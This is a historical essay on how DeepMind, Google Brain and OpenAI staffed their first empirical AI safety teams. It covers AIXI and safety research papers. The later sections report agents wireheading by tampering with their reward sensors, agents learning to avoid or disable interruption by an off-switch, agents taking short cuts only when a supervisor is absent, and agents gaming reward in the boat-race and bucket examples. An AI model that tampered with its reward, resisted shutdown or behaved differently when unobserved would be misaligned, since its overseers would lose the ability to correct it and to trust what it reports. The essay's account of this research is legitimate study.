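# The first empirical AI safety teams, 2016–2021: whom they hired and from where

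## What an empirical safety team was, and how its staffing can be traced

AI safety is research on preventing AI systems from causing harm that their designers did not intend. Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making a system pursue what people want it to. Between 2016 and 2021, DeepMind, Google Brain, OpenAI and a few universities formed the first groups that studied these problems by training machine-learning systems and testing what they did. Several people left OpenAI in late 2020 and early 2021, and founded Anthropic in 2021. The groups were small, and when they started, hardly anyone had both a background in machine learning and a record in safety. The groups therefore hired from theoretical computer science, physics and software companies, and in some cases hired people with no degree.

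### Experiments and proofs

These groups worked mostly on neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable numbers called weights. To make a network that recognises cats, a programmer chooses its shape and feeds it examples instead of writing rules. The computer measures how wrong the output is and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough of these shifts the network may do the task well, but it is hard to tell from the weights how it does so.

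Reinforcement learning trains a system, usually called an agent, to act in an environment such as a video game or a simulated room. After each step, the agent receives a number called the reward. Training changes the agent to increase the total reward it can expect. The reward is the obvious weak point. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in its path, the robot will probably knock it over, because the reward does not depend on what happens to the vase.

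Empirical safety work studies a problem like that through experiments. A researcher can build the room in software, train an agent in it, count the broken vases, change the reward and train again. Theoretical safety work uses definitions, proofs and argument, and around 2015 it was done mainly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, set out MIRI's programme, which included decision theory (how a reasoner should choose among actions) and logical uncertainty (how to hold degrees of belief about mathematical statements one has not had time to prove). None of this requires a trained network. An outside assessment, *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work*, describes the ideal end product as a full and principled description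 of a system that reasons and pursues a goal, ignoring efficiency. This might resemble an extended version of AIXI, the ideal agent in Marcus Hutter's mathematical theory of universal AI.

MIRI (2015) argued for this order of work because it thought that building a powerful system without understanding why it works is dangerous, and that researchers were already doing so with deep neural networks. *MIRI's Approach* calls testing "essential, but not sufficient", because a system that searches for solutions may find a bad one in the real world that no test turned up, so its designers also need to know how the search works. The experimenters' answer was largely practical. Amodei and colleagues wrote that some safety problems were "ready for experimentation today".

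A person could accept both points, and the boundary between theoretical and experimental work was never sharp. MIRI's *Aligning advanced AI with human interests* has a machine-learning agenda beside the theoretical one, although it also expresses a preference for a mathematical equation that defines general intelligence. But the choice of method mattered a great deal for staffing. A theoretical group can work with logicians and a whiteboard, while an experimental group needs computers and people who can get a neural network to train, a skill that few people concerned with safety had learned by 2015. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a review from August 2015, staff at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy judged that the field received very little dedicated attention, and that very little of this came from researchers with substantial expertise in machine learning.

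The laboratories divided the experimental work between two jobs. A research scientist chooses research questions and leads the work on them, and usually has a doctorate. A research engineer builds and runs the experiments (the simulated room, the training code, the tools for collecting data) and often has no doctorate. In practice the two jobs overlap. OpenAI's *Team update* of January 2017 lists among the new staff Jakub Pachocki, who had recently finished a doctorate on the theory of optimisation, and Christopher Berner, who had worked on a large database system at Facebook. Pachocki's background clearly fits the scientist's job and Berner's the engineer's. Szymon Sidor, on the same list, could fit either, since he had a master's degree, had done research on reinforcement learning, and had built file-processing infrastructure at Dropbox. OpenAI gave no job title for any of the three.

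### Money and people in 2015 and 2016

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014, and already had a deep-learning group of its own, Google Brain. OpenAI followed in December 2015, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman among its founders. Between these two events, a conference did much to make safety a respectable subject at such laboratories. The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run non-profit in Boston, held it in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The institute's *AI conference* (2015) describes the purpose as bringing AI builders from universities and industry together with experts in economics, law and ethics. An open letter calling for research on "robust and beneficial" AI came out shortly afterwards. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, credits the first draft to Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Daniel Dewey. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust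 AI Research* (2015) records that all three founders of DeepMind signed the letter.

Musk then gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants. The Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* reports that the first round awarded $6.5 million to 37 researchers. The Institute's announcement of 1 July 2015, reproduced in Kumar (2015), *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, gives about $7 million for 37 teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants, but this is best read as the planned amount. It matches the money available for the round, which was up to $6 million from Musk and $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy.

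The grants brought more academics into the field, but few specialists in deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses large neural networks. Open Philanthropy noted that the topic was somewhat under-represented among the funded projects. It suggested that this may have been because the organisers had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. It had no chance to ask those applicants why. In 2016, Open Philanthropy recommended a larger academic grant of $5,555,550 over five years for a new centre under Russell at Berkeley.

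Very few people did this work full time. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that spending rose from $1.75 million in 2014, nearly all of it at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, to about $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. Headcount probably grew more slowly, because the estimate assumes a researcher in industry costs about $300,000 a year, and several people had moved to DeepMind and OpenAI from non-profits and universities. According to AI Impacts, at the end of 2016 MIRI had seven research fellows and DeepMind had three to four full-time equivalents, most of whom had only just arrived. The DeepMind number rested on anecdote, and DeepMind had not confirmed it. AI Impacts put OpenAI and Google Brain at 0.5 to 1.5, but did not make clear whether that was for each or for both together. Even so, safety researchers were clearly a small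 part of these laboratories. OpenAI, for example, had 45 people in January 2017.

Counts made years later are less reliable. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) uses a model to estimate that there were about 50 technical safety researchers in 2015. Its author conceded that this was too high after a reader who was around then recalled at most 30 people. The model assigned each organisation its present headcount for every year since its founding, which gave DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) cites another recollection, of about 30 technical researchers in 2017. The true figure for 2015 and 2016 was probably a few dozen at most.

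### The roster count

The numbers are small enough to look at each person individually. A roster count tallies the backgrounds of the people on one named list, such as a paper's author list or the names in a hiring announcement. It covers five facts about each person as of the day they joined. It leaves out what they did later because the employer could not have seen that when it made the offer. The table gives the rule for each fact, using Paul Christiano, an early safety researcher at OpenAI, as an example.

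| Fact | Rule | Christiano, joining OpenAI in spring 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Field of highest degree | If a degree is under way, use its field and mark it so | Theoretical computer science (doctorate under way) |
| Highest degree completed | Finished degrees only | Unknown, below a doctorate |
| Last post | The job or place of study just before joining; note a second one held alongside | Doctoral student at Berkeley; also research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute |
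| Route of entry | How the person first got in, such as direct hire, internship, residency or transfer | Internship, then a full-time post by January 2017 |
| Earlier safety publications | Anything public before the joining date, online essays included | Yes |

These entries required four documents. Brockman's *Team update* welcomed Christiano to OpenAI in May 2016 as a doctoral student at Berkeley who had written extensively about AI safety. It named no earlier degree, so that entry is "unknown". His field comes from Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Paul Christiano, May 2, 2015* (2015), which places him in Berkeley's Theory of Computing Group. *Team update* also didn't mention that Christiano was coming as an intern, so anyone relying on it alone would have recorded him as a direct hire. MIRI's June newsletter (2016) reported both the internship and his Oxford affiliation. In January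 2017, OpenAI listed him among seven former interns who had joined full time.

In the last row, *Concrete Problems*, which Christiano co-wrote, does not count as earlier work because it appeared in June 2016, after he had arrived. The Future of Life Institute recommended a $50,000 grant for his project on human oversight of AI systems, listed in its *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023). The grant is good evidence that he was already working on safety, but it does not count either because it is not a publication.

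### What the sources can and cannot show

Hiring announcements are the best evidence for when someone arrived and what they had just been doing. Labs also used them to make new hires look good, so they include many medals and prizes. When OpenAI introduced Catherine Olsson in August 2016, it mentioned her perfect grades at MIT. The announcements are much less informative about what people had come to do. Of the 23 short biographies in OpenAI's May 2016 and January 2017 updates, only Christiano's mentions AI safety. A tally of those lists would therefore describe OpenAI's hiring in general, so the safety researchers have to be identified from the papers.

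An author list is the most useful kind of roster because it ties named people to a piece of safety work. It leaves out managers, though, who may have decided whom to hire. A tally of papers could easily miss someone like Erika Reinhardt, who joined OpenAI as Engineering Director to help manage and grow the team. An author list also leaves out hires who left early or whose projects never produced a paper, so it shows only the backgrounds of people for whom things worked out. It can include outside collaborators, such as Jacob Steinhardt, an author of *Concrete Problems* who was at Stanford and should not be counted as staff of either company on the paper. Listed affiliations can also hide internships. Christiano was a student on an internship but appeared on the same paper under "UC Berkeley", which was a fair description, and as late as September 2016 Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul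 Christiano*, still described him as a doctoral student there.

A CV is usually a better source than either for degrees and dates. But people write their own CVs, often years afterwards, and may leave out a short or unhappy job or use a job title they received later. CVs seldom show how someone heard about a job or who assessed their application.

For that, one needs people's own accounts. In interviews from the time, nobody yet knew how things would turn out, but the interviewer chose the questions and sometimes also wrote up the answers, as with Open Philanthropy's notes on Christiano. Later recollections can supply reasons that no one wrote down, but they are weak on dates. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Manke in an interview after the release of ChatGPT that Christiano "had just joined" the safety team around the time of a 2017 paper on learning from human preferences. Christiano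 had been at OpenAI since the spring of 2016. Schulman may have been thinking of Christiano's move to full-time work, which would make him roughly right, but a roster based on his remark could be a year out. When a recollection and a document from the time disagree about a date, the document should take precedence.

Totals have to show how many people's backgrounds are unknown. Suppose a list has ten names, of whom six had doctorates, one did not, and three are unknown. The share with doctorates is then somewhere between 60 and 90 per cent. Reporting it as six out of seven means assuming that the three unknown people resemble the rest. That assumption may well be wrong, because people with doctorates tend to leave more records, such as theses and academic pages, than engineers do. On a list of ten, reclassifying one person also changes the share by ten percentage points.

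Some people appear on more than one list, so adding the lists together would count them more than once. OpenAI's May 2016 update names eight people and its January 2017 update names 22, but Christiano and Prafulla Dhariwal are on both, so the two lists contain 28 people rather than 30. Each list can keep its own tally, but any total across lists has to count each person once, using the facts as they stood when that person first joined the employer in question. Someone who moved from one laboratory to another has a separate row for each move but still counts as one person in the total.

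## Starting a team with theorists: DeepMind

Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind in London in September 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, worried about safety well before the company had a safety team. He had done his doctorate with Marcus Hutter, and his thesis included a mathematical definition of intelligence. By January 2017, according to NZEdge's profile *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*, he was leading DeepMind's work on safety and spending much of his time on hiring. It is uncertain when the team formed. Business Insider reported three arrivals in November 2016 but could not establish the team's starting date.

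A year later, the team's first large experimental paper had eight authors, at least four of whom had worked on universal AI, Hutter's theory of an ideal agent. That is a high share for such a small branch of theoretical computer science, and the theory's content partly explains it.

### The agent AIXI

Hutter set out the theory in a technical report of December 2000, while he was at IDSIA, a research institute near Lugano in Switzerland. In that report, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2000), he joined two older ideas. Decision theory shows how an agent should act if it already knows how likely each outcome is. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction shows how to predict a sequence from an unknown source: keep every computer program that could have produced the sequence so far, and give the shorter programs more weight. Hutter called the combined agent AIXI, and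 it fits on one line, as he pointed out in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012):

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program that represents one way the world might work. A general-purpose computer $U$ (formally, a universal Turing machine) runs $q$ on the agent's actions $a_1 \ldots a_m$ and outputs the observation $o$ and the reward $r$ that the agent would receive at each step. The last sum covers every program whose output matches the history so far plus one possible future. Each program has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves its weight. The term in square brackets is the total reward from the present step $k$ to the final step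 $m$.

The alternating sums and maxima describe how the agent plans. For each future step, it takes a weighted sum over what it might see and picks the best action given what it will have seen by then. It carries out the first action of the best plan, observes the result and calculates again.

Suppose only two programs fit the history so far. Program A is 3 bits long and program B is 5 bits long, so their weights are 1/8 (4/32) and 1/32. Real programs would be much longer, and infinitely many would fit. The agent has two buttons. The left button gives a reward of 1 in both environments, while the right button gives nothing in A and 4 in B.

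| Steps left | Plan | Total reward in A | Total reward in B | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | 1 | 1 | 5/32 |
| 1 | Right | 0 | 4 | 4/32 |
| 2 | Left, then left | 2 | 2 | 10/32 |
| 2 | Right, then whichever button has proved better | 1 | 8 | 12/32 |

With one step left, AIXI presses the left button. With two steps left, it presses the right one, because the result will show which environment it is in. If the reward is 0, program B no longer matches the history, and the agent goes back to the left button. If the reward is 4, program A no longer matches, and the agent presses right again. So AIXI explores when it has enough time left to use what it learns, although the formula contains no instruction to explore.

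The example also shows a weakness, because the length of a program depends on the computer $U$ that runs it. On a different machine, A might take 5 bits and B 3 bits, and then the right button would win even with one step left, by 16/32 to 5/32. Hutter's introduction to the theory, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, claims to give strong arguments that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". He proved that no agent can beat AIXI in one environment without doing worse than it in another. But as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out, an agent that starts out knowing a lot about the Earth will do better on Earth, and nobody should want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. In work that included *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), Jan Leike, one of Hutter's doctoral students, reached the harsher conclusion that AIXI is not optimal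 in any objective sense, because its optimality depends on the choice of $U$.

Nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to run infinitely many programs and no procedure can calculate the exact weights in finite time. Hutter also described a version that runs only programs up to $l$ bits long, each for at most $t$ steps. Its computing time grows as $t \cdot 2^l$, which is about $10^{30} \cdot t$ for a limit of 100 bits. Researchers later built much cruder approximations, and Hutter reports that one of them learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without knowing the rules.

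### Why the theory led to safety questions

AIXI maximises the numbers it receives as rewards, and nothing in its formula refers to what the designers wanted. The programs it considers as possible models of the world include some in which the agent takes control of those numbers. If such a program fits the history and the agent can reach the controls, taking them over will usually be the best plan. Researchers call this wireheading.

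*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of universal agents, includes a very simple example in which an agent moves around a grid and earns ordinary rewards. One tile lets the agent alter its own sensors so that every later reward reads as the largest whole number the programming language can safely handle, about $10^{16}$, which is far more than it could earn on the grid without tampering. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had already proved a general version in 2011, showing that any reinforcement learning agent would be vulnerable to a "delusion box" that could change what the agent observed.

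This is much more worrying than the broken vase in *Concrete Problems*. A designer who notices the vase can add a penalty for breaking it, but an agent that controls the reward signal can overwrite the penalty. Everitt and Hutter therefore proposed a different kind of agent in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), one that treats rewards as evidence about what it should value. A constraint on its actions removes the incentive to tamper with that evidence, so the designers would not have to list in advance which actions count as tampering.

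AIXI is a theory of an agent that can do anything computable, which makes it a natural place to ask such questions. In 2012 no existing system was capable enough for these questions to matter, but a student using AIXI could assume the capability and prove what would follow. There were few other formal models for a thesis on the behaviour of very capable agents.

### Who came, and from where

Orseau was a research scientist at DeepMind by June 2016. He had been publishing on universal AI since at least 2011, including work on self-modification and mortality in artificial agents and on the delusion box. He had also written with Hutter. He is the first member of the group whose safety work at the company can be dated.

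Leike joined DeepMind in November 2016. In a Future of Life Institute interview, *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (December 2019), he recalled becoming interested in general AI and its safety around 2012, while doing a master's degree in Germany and working on software verification. He came across AIXI while reading online and was excited that it was possible to prove things about it. Hutter had by then moved to the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra, and Leike went there for his doctorate. For part of his research, he collaborated with MIRI on agents that have to predict other agents like themselves. AIXI cannot do this because it assumes a computable environment and is not itself computable. He then spent about six months as a postdoctoral researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford.

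Tom Everitt was another of Hutter's doctoral students at ANU. By November 2017 he was listing both DeepMind and ANU as his affiliations, which would fit an internship or an early start before he finished his doctorate. The Canberra group was close-knit. For example, Martin, Everitt and Hutter thanked Leike for reading their drafts in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

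Two of the three arrivals in November 2016 came from elsewhere. Viktoriya Krakovna had a doctorate in statistics from Harvard and had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that organized the Puerto Rico conference. Pedro Ortega had a doctorate in machine learning from Cambridge and had applied ideas from information theory and statistical physics to sequences of decisions. Business Insider described all three as research scientists, and Krakovna announced on Twitter that they had joined the safety group together. Counting Orseau, the group had four people in a company of about 400. AI Impacts also estimated that it had four at the end of 2016.

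### How DeepMind judged Leike, and what it wanted by 2018

Leike described the application process in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, a March 2018 podcast interview (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). He called his own case somewhat atypical. DeepMind was still building its technical safety team, which was very small, so all three founders interviewed him. Candidates usually also took the DeepMind quiz, a long series of questions on computer science, mathematics, statistics and machine learning. He did not say whether he had taken it.

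Interviews with all three founders suggest that DeepMind took the post seriously but had no settled way of judging a safety researcher, which is unsurprising because the safety group had only about four members. The quiz would test a candidate's technical knowledge but reveal much less about whether they could choose a good problem in a field with few agreed problems. Leike thought this ability mattered a great deal. The signs he looked for were that a person kept thinking about unanswered questions in their spare time and could explain a new idea clearly to someone unfamiliar with it. Dario Amodei of OpenAI had earlier advised listeners to test themselves by quickly implementing models from recent papers. Leike put less weight on this, partly because DeepMind had research engineers who specialised in implementation.

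By the time of the interview, the team wanted to grow but was finding it difficult. According to Leike, too few people were excited about safety and had a doctorate in machine learning or equivalent experience. He considered this shortage much more serious than any shortage of money. He advised people to learn to do machine learning research first and turn to safety later, perhaps towards the end of a doctorate, because the two used the same tools. In his experience, people who set out early as independent safety researchers tended not to do well. He accepted some substitutes for a doctorate, such as a year in Google Brain's residency programme, and said that research engineers did not strictly need a doctorate.

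Leike called his doctorate a machine-learning one, although his thesis consisted of theorems about agents that nobody could run. Someone who read the requirement strictly in 2018 might have doubted that Leike met it in 2016. He had gone to Oxford intending to do theory and changed his mind around the time he moved to DeepMind.

He gave his reasons in the 2019 interview. When he started his doctorate, nobody knew what kind of system might lead to general AI, so a theory that applied to any of them seemed the safest choice. Then DeepMind combined reinforcement learning with deep neural networks, first to play Atari games and then to beat a world-class player at Go, and he concluded that this method was promising. His theoretical tools did not fit it. The known guarantees for reinforcement learning mostly cover small problems in which the agent can keep a separate estimate for every situation.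 Once a function has to estimate values for situations the agent has not met, there are examples with only two states in which learning breaks down, and deep networks make the mathematics much harder. Many able people had tried to extend the guarantees to such systems. He could either join them or run experiments on agents that already existed.

Leike still thought other people should do theory, but he believed he had got lost in details that mattered for publishing a paper on AIXI and did not apply to real systems.

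### An off-switch, first as a theorem

The team's published work changed in the same way. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, studied how to stop an agent without teaching it to avoid being stopped. MIRI announced the result on 1 June 2016 in *New paper safely interruptible agents*. Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and was a research associate at MIRI, so DeepMind's early safety work drew on the older theoretical groups for co-authors as well as recruits.

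Their example is a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot gets no reward for those trips, so its average reward for working outside is at most 0.5. Because of the interruptions, it learns to stay indoors, even though the designers' reward was correct.

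Orseau and Armstrong's solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. When someone presses the button, a different set of instructions takes over with probability $\theta_t$, and otherwise the agent carries on as before. An agent is safely interruptible if, in the long run, it learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again, even as $\theta_t$ rises towards 1.

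Whether an ordinary learning algorithm meets this condition depends on a small detail. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step they move the estimate towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$$

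Here $r_t$ is the reward just received, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning uses the best action available in the next state, whatever the agent does there, while Sarsa uses the action the agent takes. If an interruption forces a bad action, Sarsa, unlike Q-learning, counts the result against the state where it happened.

The paper gives an example with $\gamma = 0.5$. One course of action earns 1 at every step, for a total value of 2, and another earns 0.9 at every step, for a total of 1.8. People can interrupt the agent only on the better course, and if pressing the button works at least half the time, the value of that course drops below 1.75. An agent that factors in the interruptions will therefore choose the course that earns 0.9, where nobody can interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning avoids this problem in the long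 run and that Sarsa does not. They also showed that Sarsa can be fixed by having it update on the action it would have chosen without the interruption.

They then returned to universal AI. AIXI does not explore enough to be a good candidate, so they used a related agent that Tor Lattimore and Hutter had designed to learn optimal behaviour in any deterministic computable environment. With two small changes, this agent is also safely interruptible. The result answered a worry that any sufficiently intelligent agent would resist being shut down, because this ideal agent would learn not to.

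The guarantee holds only in the limit of endless time. For the universal agent, the probability that a press works rises only as $1 - 1/\log(t+1)$. With natural logarithms, about 7 per cent of presses would still fail after a million steps. The agent's original rate of exploration would have required an even slower rise, with about 38 per cent failing at the same point. The paper also assumes that the reward function is right, so it does not address wireheading. The authors trained no agent, and they did not know whether every learning algorithm could be made safe in this way.

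### The same problems as experiments

Seventeen months later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned the off-switch and several other theoretical problems into small video games. Each game is a grid of at most ten by ten cells, in which an agent can move up, down, left or right. In most of them it loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching a goal. The agent sees this reward, as usual, but never sees a second score, the performance function, which measures what the researchers actually want. Leike and colleagues call a problem one of specification if the two scores differ, and one of robustness if they are the same and the difficulty is in earning the reward reliably.

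The team tested two deep reinforcement learning agents, Rainbow and A2C. Rainbow learns off-policy, like Q-learning, which means it can learn about the best behaviour while doing something else. A2C is an on-policy agent, like Sarsa, and learns the value of what it actually does. Each agent trained for a million steps, from 20 random starting points.

| Environment | The test | Result |
|---|---|---|
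| Off-switch | A button disables an interruption that stops the agent half the time | A2C learned to press it; Rainbow ignored the interruptions |
| Side effects | The shortest route pushes a box where nobody can move it back | Both took the shortest route |
| Absent supervisor | A short cut costs 30 points, but only when a supervisor is present | Both took it when the supervisor was away |
| Boat race | Stepping back and forth on one tile pays as well as going round the track | Both stepped back and forth |
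| Tomato watering | A bucket over the agent's head makes every plant look watered | Both used the bucket |
| Whisky and gold | Whisky pays 5 points, then makes most of the agent's moves random | Rainbow drank it; a Sarsa version of Rainbow did not |
| Lava world | The safe crossing moves by one cell after training | Average scores of -72.5 (Rainbow) and -78.5 (A2C) |
| Friend or foe | A friend, an enemy or chance decides which box holds the reward | A2C did almost as well as possible; Rainbow ended up doing badly against the enemy |
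| Island navigation | The agent must never touch the water, even while learning | Both reached the goal, after entering the water more than 100 times |

Off-policy learning makes Rainbow indifferent to interruptions in the off-switch game, which is what the designers want, but it does harm in the whisky game. There, Rainbow values a drink as if it could walk straight to the gold afterwards, although it will actually stagger about at random. The Sarsa version learns from the staggering and walks round the flask. So no simple rule such as "use off-policy agents" would have made both games safe.

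Theory had predicted that Rainbow would be indifferent to the off-switch, but this result appeared only after the team changed Rainbow's code so that, when an interruption replaced the agent's move, the update used the move that actually happened. The proof was about Q-learning, and it did not automatically hold for a program that was supposed to implement Q-learning.

Some of the other results are less informative than they look. The team discarded the worst quarter of its training runs because A2C sometimes collapsed. This makes the agents look better at earning reward, but it does not explain the unsafe behaviour of those that had learned well. A more basic objection is that the specification games are unfair, since an agent cannot aim at a score it never sees. Leike and colleagues accepted that these algorithms should be expected to fail, but replied that real-world designers also leave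 things out of the reward, and that people would want an agent to follow the spirit of its instructions. That is a good reason to build the games, but because the failures were expected, they were not much of a discovery. The paper's main contribution was a shared set of tests that other researchers could download and try to pass.

A programmer could make an agent pass a game by writing the game's hidden score into it, but this would not show how the agent would behave in any other environment. The paper called for methods that would generalise, and warned that tests can reveal a problem but cannot show that none exists.

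The choice of games reflects who was on the team. The tomato game is a version of Orseau's delusion box, with a bucket as the box, and the off-switch game comes from his work with Armstrong. Everitt had published on self-modification, the subject of the whisky game, and Ortega had studied how an agent can tell a friendly environment from a hostile one. Other ideas came from outside DeepMind. Researchers at MIRI helped to develop the absent-supervisor game, and a suggestion from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord led to the tomato game. The theorists now needed people who could train agents. Even getting the agents to earn the visible reward on these tiny grids took a good deal of tuning.

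### The eight authors

| Author | Field of highest degree | Highest degree completed | Last post | Route of entry | Earlier safety publications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Machine learning (with Hutter) | Doctorate | Postdoctoral researcher, Future of Humanity Institute | Direct hire | Yes |
| Miljan Martic | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Viktoriya Krakovna | Statistics | Doctorate | Unknown | Direct hire | Unknown |
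| Pedro Ortega | Machine learning | Doctorate | Unknown | Direct hire | Unknown |
| Tom Everitt | Computer science (with Hutter, under way) | Unknown, below a doctorate | Doctoral student, ANU | Unknown | Yes |
| Andrew Lefrancq | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Laurent Orseau | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| Shane Legg | Artificial intelligence (with Hutter) | Doctorate | Research associate, University College London | Founder | Unknown |

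Four of the eight had doctorates and one was still working on his. It is unknown whether the other three had doctorates, so the share lies between 50 and 88 per cent. Three had trained with Hutter and a fourth, Orseau, wrote papers with him, so half the list had a background in universal AI.

The roster method tends to miss the backgrounds of engineers, as Martic and Lefrancq show. The paper gives no job titles, but both men had done other work at DeepMind that involved building and running systems. Lefrancq co-wrote the 2016 paper on DeepMind Lab, a three-dimensional game world for training agents. Martic worked on the 2017 paper about learning from human preferences that DeepMind wrote with OpenAI. If both were engineers, the team had roughly one engineer for every three scientists, and the background of every engineer is missing. In that case, the half of the list with a background in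 universal AI made up four of the six scientists.

### Growth to 2021

By December 2019 the group had become large enough to divide. Leike told the Future of Life Institute that DeepMind's technical artificial general intelligence (AGI) safety team had roughly three subteams. One modelled the incentives agents would have in different situations, a subject close to Everitt's earlier papers. Another studied how trained agents made decisions, by watching what they did and looking inside their networks. Leike led the third, which tried to train agents on a reward learned from people's judgements.

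The team was recruiting engineers with a master's degree in machine learning or practical experience training deep networks, and scientists with a doctorate or the equivalent. It also took interns early in a doctorate. The team did not ask for a background in universal AI or previous work on safety in any of these descriptions.

DeepMind, which had about 700 staff by March 2019 according to Timelines' *Timeline of DeepMind*, also did safety work outside this team. Pushmeet Kohli, a computer-vision researcher who came from Microsoft in 2017, built up a group on robustness and verification. The group looked for inputs that make a network fail, and for ways to prove that no such input exists within given limits. This work was closer to ordinary software testing than to wireheading, and it let DeepMind hire people who had never thought about general AI.

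Geoffrey Irving joined from OpenAI in 2019, and Rohin Shah followed after finishing a doctorate at Berkeley in 2020. Leike left for OpenAI in early 2021. By the spring of 2022, two teams, Alignment and Scalable Alignment, were advertising for staff, and Scalable Alignment was willing to take cognitive scientists with no machine learning experience.

### Shared training, or people Legg knew

Legg, a former student of Hutter's, was well placed to recruit Hutter's other students to DeepMind's first safety team. He led the safety work, spent much of his time on recruitment and was one of the three founders who interviewed Leike. He knew what a doctorate with Hutter involved and could easily have asked his old supervisor about a candidate. They were still in touch professionally, and in 2017 they published a paper with Everitt, Krakovna and Orseau on agents whose reward signal is corrupted.

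But Legg and Leike were not students together. Legg finished his thesis in 2008, after working with Hutter in Switzerland, and Leike arrived in Canberra some years later. Leike does not mention an introduction from Hutter or Legg in either interview. He may have had one, since people often leave such things out, but the only evidence is that one would have been easy to arrange.

Leike's own story suggests another explanation. He was interested in the safety of general AI before he had heard of Hutter, and chose Hutter because AIXI was a way to study it. DeepMind was openly trying to build general AI at a time when many researchers avoided the subject. Someone with Leike's interests might have ended up both with Hutter and at DeepMind without anybody's help, and DeepMind had very few such people to hire.

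DeepMind also employed people from this field for reasons unconnected with safety. Joel Veness and David Silver, who had worked with Hutter on the approximation of AIXI that learned to play Pacman, both co-wrote DeepMind's 2015 paper on Atari games. A company full of reinforcement learning researchers would probably have hired some of Hutter's students no matter who ran the safety team.

Shared training therefore accounts for three of the eight authors, and a shared research subject for a fourth. Legg's contacts may have helped with any of them, but there is no evidence that they decided any of the hires. Hutter himself moved to DeepMind only in 2019, when the team was already hiring more widely. Legg could also draw on contacts outside Hutter's circle. Krakovna had no connection with universal AI, but she had co-founded the institute whose open letter on AI all three of DeepMind's founders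 signed in 2015. They therefore very likely knew of her work before she applied.

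## Safety researchers inside Google Brain and their move to OpenAI

Safety work at Google Brain grew out of the personal interest of a few researchers, whereas DeepMind's safety team had one of the company's founders recruiting for it. Google Brain left researchers largely free to choose their topics, so they could write about safety without first setting up a safety team. Dean (2017), in *The Google Brain Team*, described pure and applied research in many domains and counted 27 papers accepted at leading machine-learning venues in 2016. Carlini, who joined in 2018, called the position a dream job in *Career update* because he could work in the open on the problems he thought most important.

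In June 2016, three members of Brain (Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané) published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with three people from outside Google. Amodei left for OpenAI within about a month.

### Why they wrote the paper

Amodei explained his motives in an interview, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017). He had worked on speech recognition, where a network trained on 10,000 hours of American speech could transcribe Americans perfectly but fail badly, without warning, on a British or Indian accent. He wanted general principles for preventing such failures, so that engineers would not have to start over with every car or drone, and he thought very few people were looking for them.

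He was also unhappy with existing writing on AI safety, which discussed general AI in terms of utility functions and incentives and rarely suggested anything a researcher could do. Machine-learning researchers mostly thought that safety meant fear of machines rising up against their makers. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, noticed a similar impatience at that summer's White House symposia on AI, where speakers repeatedly insisted on discussing only short-term issues. According to Amodei, the six authors had each thought a little about the problem and decided to write their ideas down together.

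### Five problems and a cleaning robot

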